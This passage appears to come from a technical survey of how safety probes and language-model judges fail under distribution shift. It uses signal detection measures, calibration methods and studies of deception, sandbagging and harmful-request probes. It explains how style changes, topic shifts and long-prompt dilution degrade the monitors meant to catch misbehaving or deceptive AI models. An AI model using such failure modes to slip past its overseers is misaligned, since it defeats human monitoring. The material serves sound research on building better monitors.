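Signal detection theory, which researchers developed to study how well observers pick out faint signals from noise, has a measure for each of these problems. Let μ₁ be the mean score of the positives, μ₀ the mean score of the negatives, σ their common standard deviation and t the threshold. Then

d′ = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ

c = (t − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)/σ

The separation d′ ("d-prime", unrelated to the shift vector d) is the distance between the classes in standard deviations. The placement c is the threshold's signed distance from the midpoint between the classes. A positive c favours "no" and a negative c favours "yes".

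The familiar transcripts have d′ = 4 and c = 0. In case A, the means are −7 and −3, so d′ is still 4. Their midpoint is −5, so c = 0 − (−5) = 5. Case B has d′ = 4 and c = 10, and case C has d′ = 0 and c = 4.

AUROC depends only on d′. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives the derivation. Subtract the score of a random negative from that of a random positive. The difference is normal, with mean d′σ and standard deviation σ√2. It is above zero with probability

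AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For d′ = 4 this is 0.998. The placement c appears nowhere in the formula.

We can also calculate d′ and c from the verdicts. If H is the share of positives that the probe flags, F is the share of negatives it flags and z is the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. This calculation becomes unreliable when the verdict is nearly constant, because z is infinite at a rate of exactly 0 or 1, and close to those limits a single transcript can change the result a great deal. A nearly constant verdict therefore shows that c is extreme but gives little information about d′, which distinguishes case A from case C.

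### A probe moved to a new model

Developers often train several successors from one base model, a language model that has only learned to predict text. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model by training it on R1's outputs.

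The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests that share alarming words, such as "kill" in "kill a Python process" and "kill a person." Each base probe had an AUROC between 0.878 and 0.931 on kinds of prompt absent from its training data. Moving the probe to a successor changed its AUROC by −0.011 to +0.027, while the direction from the average safe activation to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°.

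The score formula explains how both can be true. If the successor's safety direction has rotated by an angle θ from the probe's and nothing else has changed, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the available d′. For the distilled models, this predicts 82% to 86%. The probes kept 88% to 98%, which is consistent with some of the rotation being at right angles to w, though Tsatsos treats this comparison of four models as exploratory. Losing separation also has little effect on AUROC near the top of its range. Cutting d′ by 14% from the level that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.931 lowers AUROC only to about 0.90.

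Tsatsos also tested the probes on OR-Bench, which has 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. Distillation changed the AUROC there by between −0.015 and +0.042. With the threshold at 0, however, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. A stable ranking with more false alarms suggests that the scores had shifted upwards together, as in case A but in the other direction and by much less. The verdicts became more skewed towards "yes" but were not close to constant.

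Changing the prompts hurt performance more than changing the model did. On the base models, AUROC was 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught between 19% and 34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones, so both the ranking and the threshold worked less well. That comparison probably exaggerates the threshold problem, because the probes were trained on those same XSTest prompts. A linear classifier with thousands of weights and 450 examples tends to give its training examples extreme scores, and a threshold based on such scores would be too high for any new prompts, even from the same source.

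### Harmless requests on dangerous topics

The clearest examples of nearly constant verdicts come from *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026), which tested probes on pairs of requests about the same topic. One request in each pair asks for help with something harmful and the other for help with legitimate work, much like deploying malware versus analysing it during an authorised investigation.

For each of five language models, Schwarz averaged the activations on 100 harmful requests and on 100 ordinary instructions, and used the difference between the two averages as w. Schwarz set each probe's threshold at the fifth percentile of its scores on another 100 harmful requests, so that the probe would catch about 95% of such requests. The probes ranked new harmful requests above XSTest's safe prompts almost perfectly and flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts.

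Schwarz applied the same weights and thresholds to 70 matched pairs. The error columns in the table below show the average of the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless requests flagged. A classifier that gives every request the same verdict has an error of 50% by this measure.

| Model | AUROC, broad test | AUROC, matched pairs | Flagged, out of 140 | Error, old threshold | Error, new threshold |
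|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 139 | 49% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 138 | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 123 | 44% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 138 | 49% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 114 | 37% | 23% |

Three of the probes said "yes" to nearly every request, and the two Qwen probes were heavily skewed towards "yes". The probe for Mistral 7B flagged 69 of the 70 harmful requests and 69 of the 70 harmless ones. These equal rates imply d′ = 0, meaning that its verdicts did not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Its scores still partly separated the two groups, with an AUROC of 0.751, which corresponds to a d′ of nearly 1.

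For the last column, Schwarz chose a new threshold on some of the pairs and tested it on the others. The errors fell, which confirms that the old thresholds were badly placed. But the errors remained far above the level that an AUROC of 0.99 would allow, so the ranking had failed too.

The pairs also show why one new threshold was not enough. Within a pair, the harmful request scored higher in 58 to 65 cases out of 70, depending on the model. This rate is higher than the AUROC, which compares requests across all topics, as one would expect if each topic had its own shift. A topic's shift d adds the same w·d to both scores in a pair, so it cancels when they are compared, but it does not cancel when a request about malware is compared with one about fraud.

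Those topic shifts probably come from the training data. Harmful requests and ordinary instructions differ in subject as well as in intent. Classifiers that only counted words or short strings of characters also separated them well, with AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987, but their AUROCs fell to 0.535 and 0.567 on the matched pairs. A direction w that is partly about dangerous subjects will give high scores to everything on those subjects.

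The method used to fit the weights also affected which way the verdicts leaned on unfamiliar requests. Schwarz trained three other kinds of classifier on the same activations, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and set their thresholds by the same rule. On the matched pairs, their verdicts leaned towards "no" instead of being almost always "yes". They flagged between 0% and 21% of the harmless requests, but only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones. This may be because these classifiers fit their training data more tightly, which gives the training requests very high scores and puts the threshold above most of the new requests' scores.

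### The same medical facts in another style

Writing style can also move the scores, in a direction that is hard to guess. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, took 500 medical licensing exam questions from the MedQA dataset. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite each one in four styles, once with the correct answer and once with a wrong one. The styles were textbook prose, a patient's everyday language, a clinician's abbreviated notes and internet slang.

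The team asked four language models whether each answer was correct and recorded an activation at the end of the question. They trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested them on the other 100 in every style. The average AUROC was 0.775 on textbook prose, 0.728 on patient language, 0.696 on slang and 0.631 on clinical notes.

Mishra and colleagues also looked for the best threshold in each style, the one with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. For Llama 3 8B, on a probability scale from 0 to 1, it was 0.64 for textbook prose, 0.97 for patient language, 1.00 for clinical notes and 0.04 for slang. Even with thresholds this far apart, a fixed cut-off of 0.5 did not give constant verdicts.

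The accuracy and the F1 score at that cut-off are enough to recover the verdict counts. F1 equals 2T/(2T + E), where T is the number of correct answers that the probe recognises and E is its total number of errors. For Gemma 3 4B on clinical notes, an accuracy of 0.535 on 200 answers means 93 errors, and an F1 of 0.191 then gives T = 11. The probe therefore missed 89 of the 100 correct answers and wrongly accepted 4 of the 100 wrong ones, which makes 15 positive verdicts. The same calculation gives these numbers of "correct" verdicts out of 200, where half the answers are in fact correct:

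| Model | Textbook | Patient | Clinical notes | Slang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92 | 144 | 57 | 29 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 93 | 116 | 15 | 43 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 89 | 93 | 158 | 63 |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 | 73 | 149 | 64 |

None of these probes gave the same verdict on every input, and only the one with 15 out of 200 came close. The clinical notes moved the two Gemma probes towards "incorrect" and the Qwen and Llama probes towards "correct", although all four models received the same text. Slang moved all four towards "incorrect". Knowing only that the new inputs were clinical notes would therefore not have been enough to predict which verdict would dominate.

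The numbers in a row are harder to compare because they can come from different probes. For each style, the team picked the layer of the language model where the probe worked best. But all the probes learned from the same balanced set of textbook answers, so a count far from 100 still shows that the new style moved the scores relative to the threshold.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that a change of style shifts the scale of the scores but preserves their ranking. Their accuracies, however, suggest that weaker ranking caused more of the loss than the fixed threshold did. With the fixed threshold, average accuracy was 70% on textbook prose and 61% on the other styles. With the best threshold for each style, it was 73% and 66%. These thresholds were optimistic because they were chosen using the test labels, yet they narrowed the gap only from 9 percentage points to nearly 8. Both the ranking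 and the threshold contributed to the loss, but better thresholds would recover only a modest part of it.

Moving from MedQA to MedMCQA, a collection of questions from Indian medical entrance exams, damaged the ranking much more, with AUROC falling to between 0.52 and 0.60. Rewriting 100 of the questions in the MedQA style without changing the answers made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), so the question format did not cause the drop.

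The rewritten answers may account for some of the drop. Claude tended to make correct answers longer than wrong ones, a cue that was almost absent from the original MedMCQA questions. When the team trained and tested probes on the original MedQA answers, which also lacked the cue, AUROC was 0.653 rather than 0.775. The fall to 0.56 on MedMCQA is smaller when measured from 0.653.

### Deception probes that lose the ranking

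The evidence on deception probes is mainly about how well their scores rank answers. Kumar had Gemma 3 models give 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each of eight styles, including pirate talk, Shakespearean English, formal academic prose and sarcasm. Probes trained on plain answers had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on other plain answers. In the largest model, with 27 billion parameters, the style shifts reduced the AUROCs to chance.

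An AUROC of 0.5 puts these probes with case C, at d′ = 0, but does not determine c, so the probe might have called all, half, or none of the pirate answers deceptive. The direction w was at fault, because broader training data restored the ranking on other styles.

In 29% to 41% of the cases labelled deceptive, the model had given the right answer despite an instruction to lie. In both models Kumar checked, the probe did as well on these cases as on real lies, so it may have detected an intention to deceive, or only the presence of the instruction.

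When Kumar changed the kind of deception rather than the style, some rankings reversed. A probe trained on false answers to factual questions had an AUROC of 0.147 on the 27-billion-parameter model when detecting statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs. This corresponds to a d′ of about −1.5, meaning that honest statements usually scored higher than deceptive ones. Adding the same number to every score cannot cause this reversal, because it preserves their order. Equivalent probes had AUROCs of 0.753 on the 12-billion-parameter model and about 0.22 on the two smaller models.

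Yoo and Skapars (2026) looked more closely at how w fails in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They trained a probe on role-play dialogues with Llama 3.1 8B. Its AUROCs were 0.874 and 0.706 on two other datasets, in which an AI agent concealed insider trading, and 0.606 on a third that involved sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Probes trained on each new dataset reached 0.869 to 0.950, so the activations did contain usable information.

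The researchers then split the role-play activations into principal components, the directions in which they vary most. They used labels from the new datasets to search the top 100 components for a small set that transferred well, but still learned the weights from the role-play data alone. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset with about 15 components, and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. The original probe had learned something general about deception but mixed it with features of role-play.

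The extra features can harm the scores in two ways. If a role-play feature varies among the new transcripts for reasons unrelated to deception, it adds noise to w·h and lowers d′. If it has the same unusual value in all of them, it adds a constant to w·h and changes c. Yoo and Skapars measured AUROC, which reflects the noise but not the constant. An AUROC of 0.606 implies a d′ of about 0.4, and with that d′ the verdicts could be evenly split or all the same.

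### Long prompts and the pooling rule

In the cases so far, each input's score comes from a single activation vector. The probes on Google's Gemini models combine scores from many tokens, so the length of a prompt can change the final score even if w and b suit every token. In their main experiments, Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on short prompts and used long prompts only for testing.

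On long prompts, the averaging probe's verdict is almost always "no", which corresponds to d′ ≈ 0.2 and c ≈ 2.5. The variant that caught nearly all the long attacks but raised more false alarms has d′ ≈ 3.2 and c ≈ −0.5. The averaging probe's c is certainly extreme, but its d′ may not be so small, because verdict rates can understate how well a probe ranks inputs, as they did on Mistral 7B.

Dilution is a likely cause of missed attacks in long prompts. Suppose a probe averages its token scores, ordinary tokens score −1, and an attack consists of 1,000 tokens that score +19. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is +1 and the probe detects the attack. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.98, close to the −1 of a harmless prompt, and the probe classifies both prompts as harmless.

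This compresses the scores as in case B, but it can also make the ranking worse. If an attack stays the same length while the prompt grows to n tokens, its contribution to the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Random variation in the average shrinks more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n if the tokens vary independently. The separation d′ then falls by a factor of about 9.5 as the prompt grows from 10,000 to 900,000 tokens.

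Taking the maximum score instead avoids dilution, but it can make a "yes" verdict more likely for long prompts. Suppose each harmless token has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold. A harmless prompt of 10,000 tokens then has about a 10% chance of a false alarm. At 900,000 tokens, the chance is above 99.9%.

Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with attention probes, which average the tokens using learned weights. These probes flagged too many long prompts. Their alternative, MultiMax, learns several sets of weights, takes the highest-scoring token for each and adds up the results. It was more accurate than the earlier designs on long prompts, so a maximum can evidently work when harmless tokens with high scores are rare enough. The team's probe that came close to a constant "yes" on long prompts had a threshold about 0.9 standard deviations below the average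 harmless score, assuming those scores were normally distributed. Because the probe caught every attack, its d′ cannot be calculated from these rates, and it may have ranked attacks above harmless prompts well or badly.

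## The prior lean of language models in yes-or-no questions

When a language model reads a transcript and answers "yes" or "no" in words, one answer may start out more likely than the other. If this lean is strong enough, the model gives every transcript the same answer, just as a probe with a badly placed threshold does. A team can see and move a probe's threshold, but nobody has set one for the language model.

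### Lean plus evidence

For an input x, take the probabilities that the model gives to "yes" and "no", rescaled so that they add up to 1. The log-odds of "yes" are

ℓ(x) = ln [P(yes | x) / P(no | x)]

This number is zero when the two words are equally likely and positive when "yes" is more likely. To measure the lean, replace the transcript with a content-free input, such as a blank or "N/A", which holds no evidence on the question. Let a be the log-odds of "yes" on the blank, and let e(x) be whatever the transcript adds to them. Then

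ℓ(x) = a + e(x)

and "yes" is the more likely word exactly when e(x) is greater than −a.

For the model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.20 on a blank input, a = ln(0.20/0.80) ≈ −1.39. A transcript with evidence of +2 raises P(yes) to 0.65, so the verdict is "yes". If an unfamiliar writing style halves that evidence, P(yes) is 0.40 and the verdict is "no". With no evidence left, the verdict depends only on the lean, as it did in image networks when the evidence faded.

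This assumes that the software picks the more likely word. Some software instead picks the word at random according to the probabilities. A P(yes) of 0.20 then produces a "yes" for about one transcript in five, so only an extreme lean leads to a constant verdict.

Bayes' rule has the same form. It adds the log-odds before the evidence to the log of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the true answer is "yes" than if it is "no". For a language model, the equation holds only because e(x) is defined as the difference, so e(x) may not reflect how strongly a transcript supports "yes", and the lean on real text may differ from the lean on a blank.

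### Where the lean comes from

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-3 on prompts that contain a few labelled examples followed by the text to classify. The model favoured some answers partly because those words are more common. On a topic dataset with 14 equally frequent classes, it answered "book" 11 times as often as "artist", and it tended to choose class names more often if they were more frequent on the web (r = 0.67).

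GPT-3 also tended to repeat the most common label among the examples in its prompt, and it favored the label of the last example even more strongly. In one prompt for classifying film reviews, three-quarters of the examples were positive but the last was negative, and GPT-3 answered "negative" nearly 90% of the time. Reversing the order of two examples in another prompt cut accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%.

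A model that leaned toward one answer could still rank inputs well. With one prompt, GPT-3 often gave reviews a high probability of being positive, so the default cut-off of 0.5 produced many false positives. Raising the cut-off to 0.68 would have made the model 94% accurate.

The subject of the text can also create a lean. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave the open model GPT-J random English words and asked whether they were hateful or neutral. The model favoured neither label. When they drew the random words from tweets collected for hate-speech detection, the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95, although the dataset's two classes were nearly balanced. The topic's vocabulary pushed every tweet towards "hate", much as the vocabulary of dangerous subjects made probes more likely to flag harmless requests.

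The wording of the question can also change how often a model answers "yes". In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models whether conclusions follow from sentences with words such as "probably" and "must". Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 23.5% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid", and 84.5% of the time when the same questions used "not correct" or "not valid". English speakers often use "Is it not correct that...?" to invite agreement, so the two versions may not have quite the same meaning.

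Fine-tuning often weakens the lean. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *RBCorr*, compared base models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions. On a balanced set of reading-comprehension questions, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave its more frequent answer to 91% of the questions, compared with 63% for the fine-tuned version. Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, tried to weaken the lean deliberately by training small add-on weights on 16 labelled examples to adapt a model to a task's mix of labels.

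### Measuring the lean and removing it

Zhao and colleagues proposed a remedy called contextual calibration. It divides each answer's probability by its probability on a content-free input, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

If the model with a P(yes) of 0.20 on a blank gives a P(yes) of 0.35 on a real transcript, its uncorrected verdict is "no". Dividing each answer's probability by its probability on the blank gives 0.35/0.20 = 1.75 for "yes" and 0.65/0.80 ≈ 0.81 for "no". Rescaled so that the two sum to 1, P(yes) is 1.75/2.56 ≈ 0.68, and the corrected verdict is "yes". In log-odds, the transcript scored −0.62 and the blank −1.39, so the evidence for "yes" is the difference, +0.77. With two possible answers, the correction moves the cut-off from 0.5 to the blank's P(yes), here 0.20.

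To estimate the model's lean and correct for it, Zhao and colleagues averaged the probabilities from three content-free inputs ("N/A", an empty string and a mask marker). The correction raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, from 43.9% to 73.9% for the largest GPT-3 on news topics without examples in the prompt, but made almost no difference on some other tasks. The gain also depended on which content-free input was used. On film reviews with one example in the prompt, accuracy was 66.5% without correction, 69.1% with the word "the" as the input, and 79.3% with a string of random letters. If these inputs were all truly free of content, they should have revealed the same lean.

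A blank input also doesn't capture the part of the lean that comes from the topic. On three sets of tweets, without examples in the prompt, contextual calibration, which relies on such an input, reduced GPT-J's average F1 score from 56.0 to 30.9. Fei and colleagues therefore proposed domain-context calibration. They join random words from the unlabelled inputs into strings as long as an average input, then average the model's probabilities over 20 such strings. This raised the score on the same tweets to 65.9.

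Domain-context calibration assumes that shuffled words still indicate the topic but no longer provide evidence for a label. This is plausible when meaning depends on word order. But if most tweets in a collection are hateful and contain slurs, the shuffled words are still evidence of hate, and the method subtracts that evidence along with the model's prior lean.

Both methods can fail when the task is to compare two texts. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of deciding whether a sentence answers a question. If "N/A" replaces both, the two texts match, and the model leans towards yes. Using random words did not solve the problem. A judge that compares an AI agent's report with a log of its actions could be biased in the same way, because a blank report matches a blank log.

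Zhou and colleagues' batch calibration uses real, unlabelled inputs instead of artificial ones. It averages the log-probability of each answer over a batch of these inputs and subtracts that average from the answer's log-probability for each input. In tests on Google's PaLM 2 models with one example in the prompt, it had the highest average accuracy over 13 classification tasks.

The average over a batch equals the lean only if the evidence cancels out, which roughly requires "yes" and "no" to be equally common. Batch calibration therefore cannot distinguish a lean towards "no" from a batch in which "no" is nearly always correct. Suppose a judge's log-odds of deception have a mean of −2 on honest transcripts and +2 on deceptive ones, with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 of 200 transcripts are deceptive. The batch average is then −1.8. If that average is used as the cut-off, the judge flags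 42% of the honest transcripts, or about 80 of them. If all 200 are honest, it flags about half.

Bhatt and Ivanova's RBCorr uses labels to remove this ambiguity. It averages the log-probability of each answer over a small labelled set with equally many examples of each class, then subtracts these averages from the scores for every new input. For a yes-or-no question, this puts the cut-off midway between the average scores of the two classes, so the placement c is zero. About 100 labelled questions were enough for a stable correction.

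Their comparison of the three methods on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B shows how much the results depend on the task. All the test sets are balanced, which favours batch calibration. The last row covers questions with four possible answers.

| Questions | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration | RBCorr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 86.0% | 86.3% | 86.6% |
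| Reading comprehension | 59.0% | 70.8% | 85.5% | 87.9% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% | 85.9% | 87.5% | 87.0% |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% | 72.5% | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| Humanities exams | 52.5% | 42.5% | 52.1% | 51.8% |

A correction learned in one setting rarely works in another. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the gain in accuracy and the reduction in lean. About 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format succeeded, as did 22% of transfers to another dataset. A correction learned from old transcripts will therefore probably not fit a new kind of transcript, and RBCorr needs labelled examples of the new kind.

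### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with survey statements regardless of content. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether five models do the same, using nearly 38,000 variations of questions about legal texts. A neutral version offers two options, such as "valid" and "void" for a contract clause. Other versions ask whether the clause is valid, or whether the model agrees or disagrees that it is. Braun concluded that in English the models lean towards answering "no", whether that expresses agreement or disagreement. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

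Braun's counts do not support this reading very well. In every version, Braun compared the number of "no" answers with how often the models had chosen the second option, "void" in the example, in the neutral version. But if the question is "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", "no" means "valid". The table compares each "no" with the option it stands for, adding up the English answers of all five models:

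| Version of the question | What "no" stands for | Share of "no" answers | Share of that option in the neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is it valid?" | second option | 52% | 26% |
| "Do you agree that it is valid?" | second option | 47% | 26% |
| "Do you disagree that it is valid?" | first option | 32% | 74% |

When the question was about disagreement, all five models answered "no" much less often than matching answers would have required. In all three versions, the models moved towards the second option. This looks more like a lean against the proposition in the question than towards a particular word, although the double negative may also have confused them.

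Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, found both kinds of lean. They asked five models to answer as survey respondents with particular backgrounds. On a scale from 0 to 10, the models supported 74.5% of value statements, counting any rating above the midpoint as support. Support fell to 60.7% when they had to answer "yes" or "no". It was 65.7% when 1 meant support and 0 meant opposition, and 58.7% when the digits were swapped. Since the drop also occurred without the word "no", much of it seems to be a lean towards opposition.

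In a second experiment, the models judged whether news headlines were positive or negative. They judged 39.9% positive on a rating scale, 24.6% when arbitrary letters stood for the two answers, and 23.2% when "yes" meant positive. But when the question was whether a headline was negative, so that "no" meant positive, they judged 59.3% positive. In this last case, their lean towards the word "no" outweighed their lean towards a negative judgement.

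Bhatt and Ivanova also report a moderate lean towards "no" on yes-or-no questions in all 12 of their models. The test prompts gave two examples, the first answered "no" and the second "yes". A tendency to repeat the last label would have favoured "yes", so it cannot explain this result.

In the benchmark on probability words, 15 of the 29 models leaned towards "yes" and 14 towards "no". Hasan and colleagues score the lean as the accuracy on questions where "yes" is correct minus the accuracy on questions where "no" is correct. A model that always answers "yes" scores +1, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. The direction varied even within Alibaba's Qwen 3 family, where the scores from the smallest model to the largest were +0.84, +0.53, −0.57, +0.28, −0.39 and −0.17.

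The score reflects both a model's prior lean and how well it handles negation. On questions without negation, Claude Opus 4.7 was 89% accurate where "yes" was correct and 87% accurate where "no" was. Its overall score was still −0.25, which suggests a lean towards "no", because of negated questions such as "Is it false that...?"

The benchmark also uses the lower of the two accuracies as a guard against constant answers. A constant answer scores 0 on this measure and a coin toss scores 0.5. The smallest Qwen 3 model had an overall accuracy of 54.8% but scored only 0.095, and just 9 of the 29 models scored above 0.5. Hasan and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so these figures describe immediate answers.

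### Separating the verdict, the word and the position

Answering "no" to "Do you approve? Answer yes or no" means rejecting the proposition, using the word "no", and choosing the option printed last. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) varied these three factors separately in 1.35 million trials, with 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

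Half of the questions ask whether the model approves of an action, and the other half ask whether it opposes it. A consistent respondent who answers "yes" to the first should answer "no" to the second. Let p₊ be the probability of endorsing the action when "yes" is the word that endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. The difference d = p₊ − p₋ is zero if the answer word has no influence. Huang measures d once with "yes" printed first and once with "no" printed first, and computes

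word effect = (d with "yes" first + d with "no" first) / 2

position effect = (d with "yes" first − d with "no" first) / 2

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, the word effect was −0.70 and the position effect was −0.21, which gives a d of −0.91 with "yes" first and −0.49 with "no" first. The model leaned towards the word "no" and towards whichever option came last, so the two effects added up when "no" came last and partly cancelled out when "yes" did.

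This design cannot separate the word "yes" from affirming the proposition. Huang therefore replaced the words with the letters A and B and varied which letter affirmed the proposition and which appeared first. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no bias towards affirming (+0.04). For OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning, the bias was +0.42, although the word effect in the yes-or-no version was only −0.03. The model tended to affirm the proposition whether it expressed approval or opposition, and did so with other pairs of labels too. In the yes-or-no version, a bias towards the word "no" may cancel out the bias towards affirming, or the bias towards affirming may appear mostly when the answers are arbitrary labels.

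Huang also fits a formula much like the sum of lean and evidence:

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here σ converts log-odds to a probability, θ is the model's position on a dilemma between −1 and +1, m is the lean, and s sets how gradually the answers change around the point of indifference. Huang measures θ separately, from ratings on numerical scales. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, the endorsement probabilities for a dilemma with θ = 0.1 are 0.95 and 0.27 under the two versions of the question. At θ = 0.8, both probabilities exceed 0.99. A lean of fixed size therefore changes the verdict only when the model is close to indifference.

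Researchers can avoid the lean by not requiring fixed answers. Huang had the models state their decisions in free text and used a second model to record which option they had chosen. Recording models from two families agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both scored. The decisions also correlated well with the numerical ratings (median r = 0.87).

### A model that never answered "no finding"

The clearest evidence that a model can have information its default verdict doesn't reflect comes from medical images. *Single-Pass Decision Scores Enable Rapid Classification with Adjustable Thresholds* (Wienholt, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) tested MedGemma-27B, a version of Google's Gemma 3 fine-tuned on medical data, on 668 chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. MedGemma's developers had kept CheXpert out of its training. A majority vote of five radiologists determined the correct answers.

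One question was whether an X-ray showed "no finding", meaning that it was normal. MedGemma answered "no" to every image, so it labelled all of them abnormal. But P(yes) was usually higher for normal X-rays than for abnormal ones, with an AUROC of 0.921. The team used 234 other X-rays to choose the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity, then applied it to the test images:

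| Finding | AUROC | Sensitivity and specificity at 0.5 | New threshold | Sensitivity and specificity at new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 0.921 | 0% and 100% | 0.005 | 94.5% and 69.6% |
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.902 | 70.0% and 90.0% | 0.072 | 85.0% and 79.2% |
| Support devices (such as tubes) | 0.855 | 99.4% and 10.8% | 0.899 | 74.0% and 81.9% |

A threshold of 0.005 corresponds to odds of about 200 to 1 against "yes". At the default threshold, even the clearest normal X-ray did not provide enough evidence to overcome the lean. For support devices, the best threshold was above 0.5, at odds of about 9 to 1 in favour of "yes". A single correction for the whole model would therefore have made one of these two verdicts worse. The team could choose a threshold for 13 findings, and 11 of those thresholds were below 0.5.

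The lean may come partly from the prompt, which included an instruction to answer "no" if the image contradicted the statement or the evidence was indeterminate. The prompt also inserted each finding into "The imaging shows...", which produced the awkward statement "The imaging shows no finding". But the same instruction applied to support devices, where the model leaned towards "yes", so the instruction cannot be the whole explanation.

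A new threshold would not have helped on retinal photographs, because MedGemma's AUROC was indistinguishable from chance for both glaucoma (0.522) and normal eyes (0.467).

Wienholt and colleagues also asked the model to write its probability as a number. The written numbers ranked the X-rays less well than the yes-or-no probabilities did, with an average AUROC of 0.743 instead of 0.819 across all the findings, so they were not a substitute for adjusting the threshold on the yes-or-no probabilities. Training a model specifically for well-calibrated decisions may not solve the problem either. The team cites a benchmark of Jev, a commercial model built for this purpose, in which the probabilities ranked cases well but 0.5 was the wrong threshold for them.

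### Whether a lean is an error

Arguably, a good judge should have a lean. If 5% of transcripts are deceptive, a judge should give deception a probability of 5% before reading a transcript, and its best guess should be "no". Statisticians call a judge calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 5% happen 5% of the time. Contextual calibration has a different aim, as Zhao and colleagues point out. It adjusts the model so that it gives each answer 50% on a blank input.

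Removing a correct prior makes the verdicts less accurate. In the earlier example, 10 deceptive and 190 honest transcripts have average scores of +2 and −2, with a standard deviation of 1. A judge that ignores the prior puts its cut-off at 0 and, on average, misses 0.2 deceptive transcripts and raises 4.3 false alarms. A judge that uses the 5% prior moves the cut-off to 0.74 and, on average, misses 1.0 deceptive transcripts and raises 0.6 false alarms. Using the prior therefore reduces total errors from about 4.6 to 1.6.

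A correct prior can even produce a constant verdict. If the two averages are only one standard deviation apart, the judge with the 5% prior needs a very high score to answer "yes", so it answers "no" to all 200 transcripts in about 88% of such batches. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, these are the best verdicts it can give from such weak evidence.

It is a mistake to present default verdicts as findings. If the base rate of dishonesty is 0.05, a judge's estimate of 0.05 means that the transcript gave it no evidence either way, while an estimate of 0.0001 means that the transcript contained strong evidence of honesty. A threshold of 0.5 turns both into "no", so someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether the transcript contributed anything.

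The objection also applies only to leans that represent beliefs about the world. The share of deceptive transcripts does not depend on which answer is printed first or which example comes last in the prompt, yet both can change a model's lean. The lean should not depend on the answer word either. If every transcript is either deceptive or honest, P(yes) for "Is this deceptive?" on a blank should equal P(no) for "Is this honest?" A model that leans towards the word "no" fails this test because it answers "no" to both questions.

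A prior that is sensible for one population can be wrong for another. Fei and colleagues imagine a model that decides from a medical description whether a person is sick or healthy. People mostly write such descriptions about the sick, so a lean towards "sick" may be reasonable. That lean becomes an error if a clinic uses the model to screen the general public, most of whom are healthy.

If the team knows the true share π of deceptive transcripts, it can replace the model's lean with the right prior:

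corrected log-odds = ℓ(x) − a + ln [π / (1 − π)]

In the worked example, the transcript's evidence was +0.77. Contextual calibration in effect sets π to 50%, which gives P(yes) = 0.68. With π at 5%, the last term is −2.94 and P(yes) is 0.10, so the verdict goes back to "no". Changing the verdict to "yes" is right only if more than about 32% of the transcripts are deceptive.

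## Default answers of language models that read activations

An activation oracle takes activations as input, like a probe, so its input can differ from its training data. It replies in words, like a language model judging a transcript, and can lean towards one answer. When it replies in free text, its default may be a number, a name or a stock phrase.

### How an activation enters the oracle

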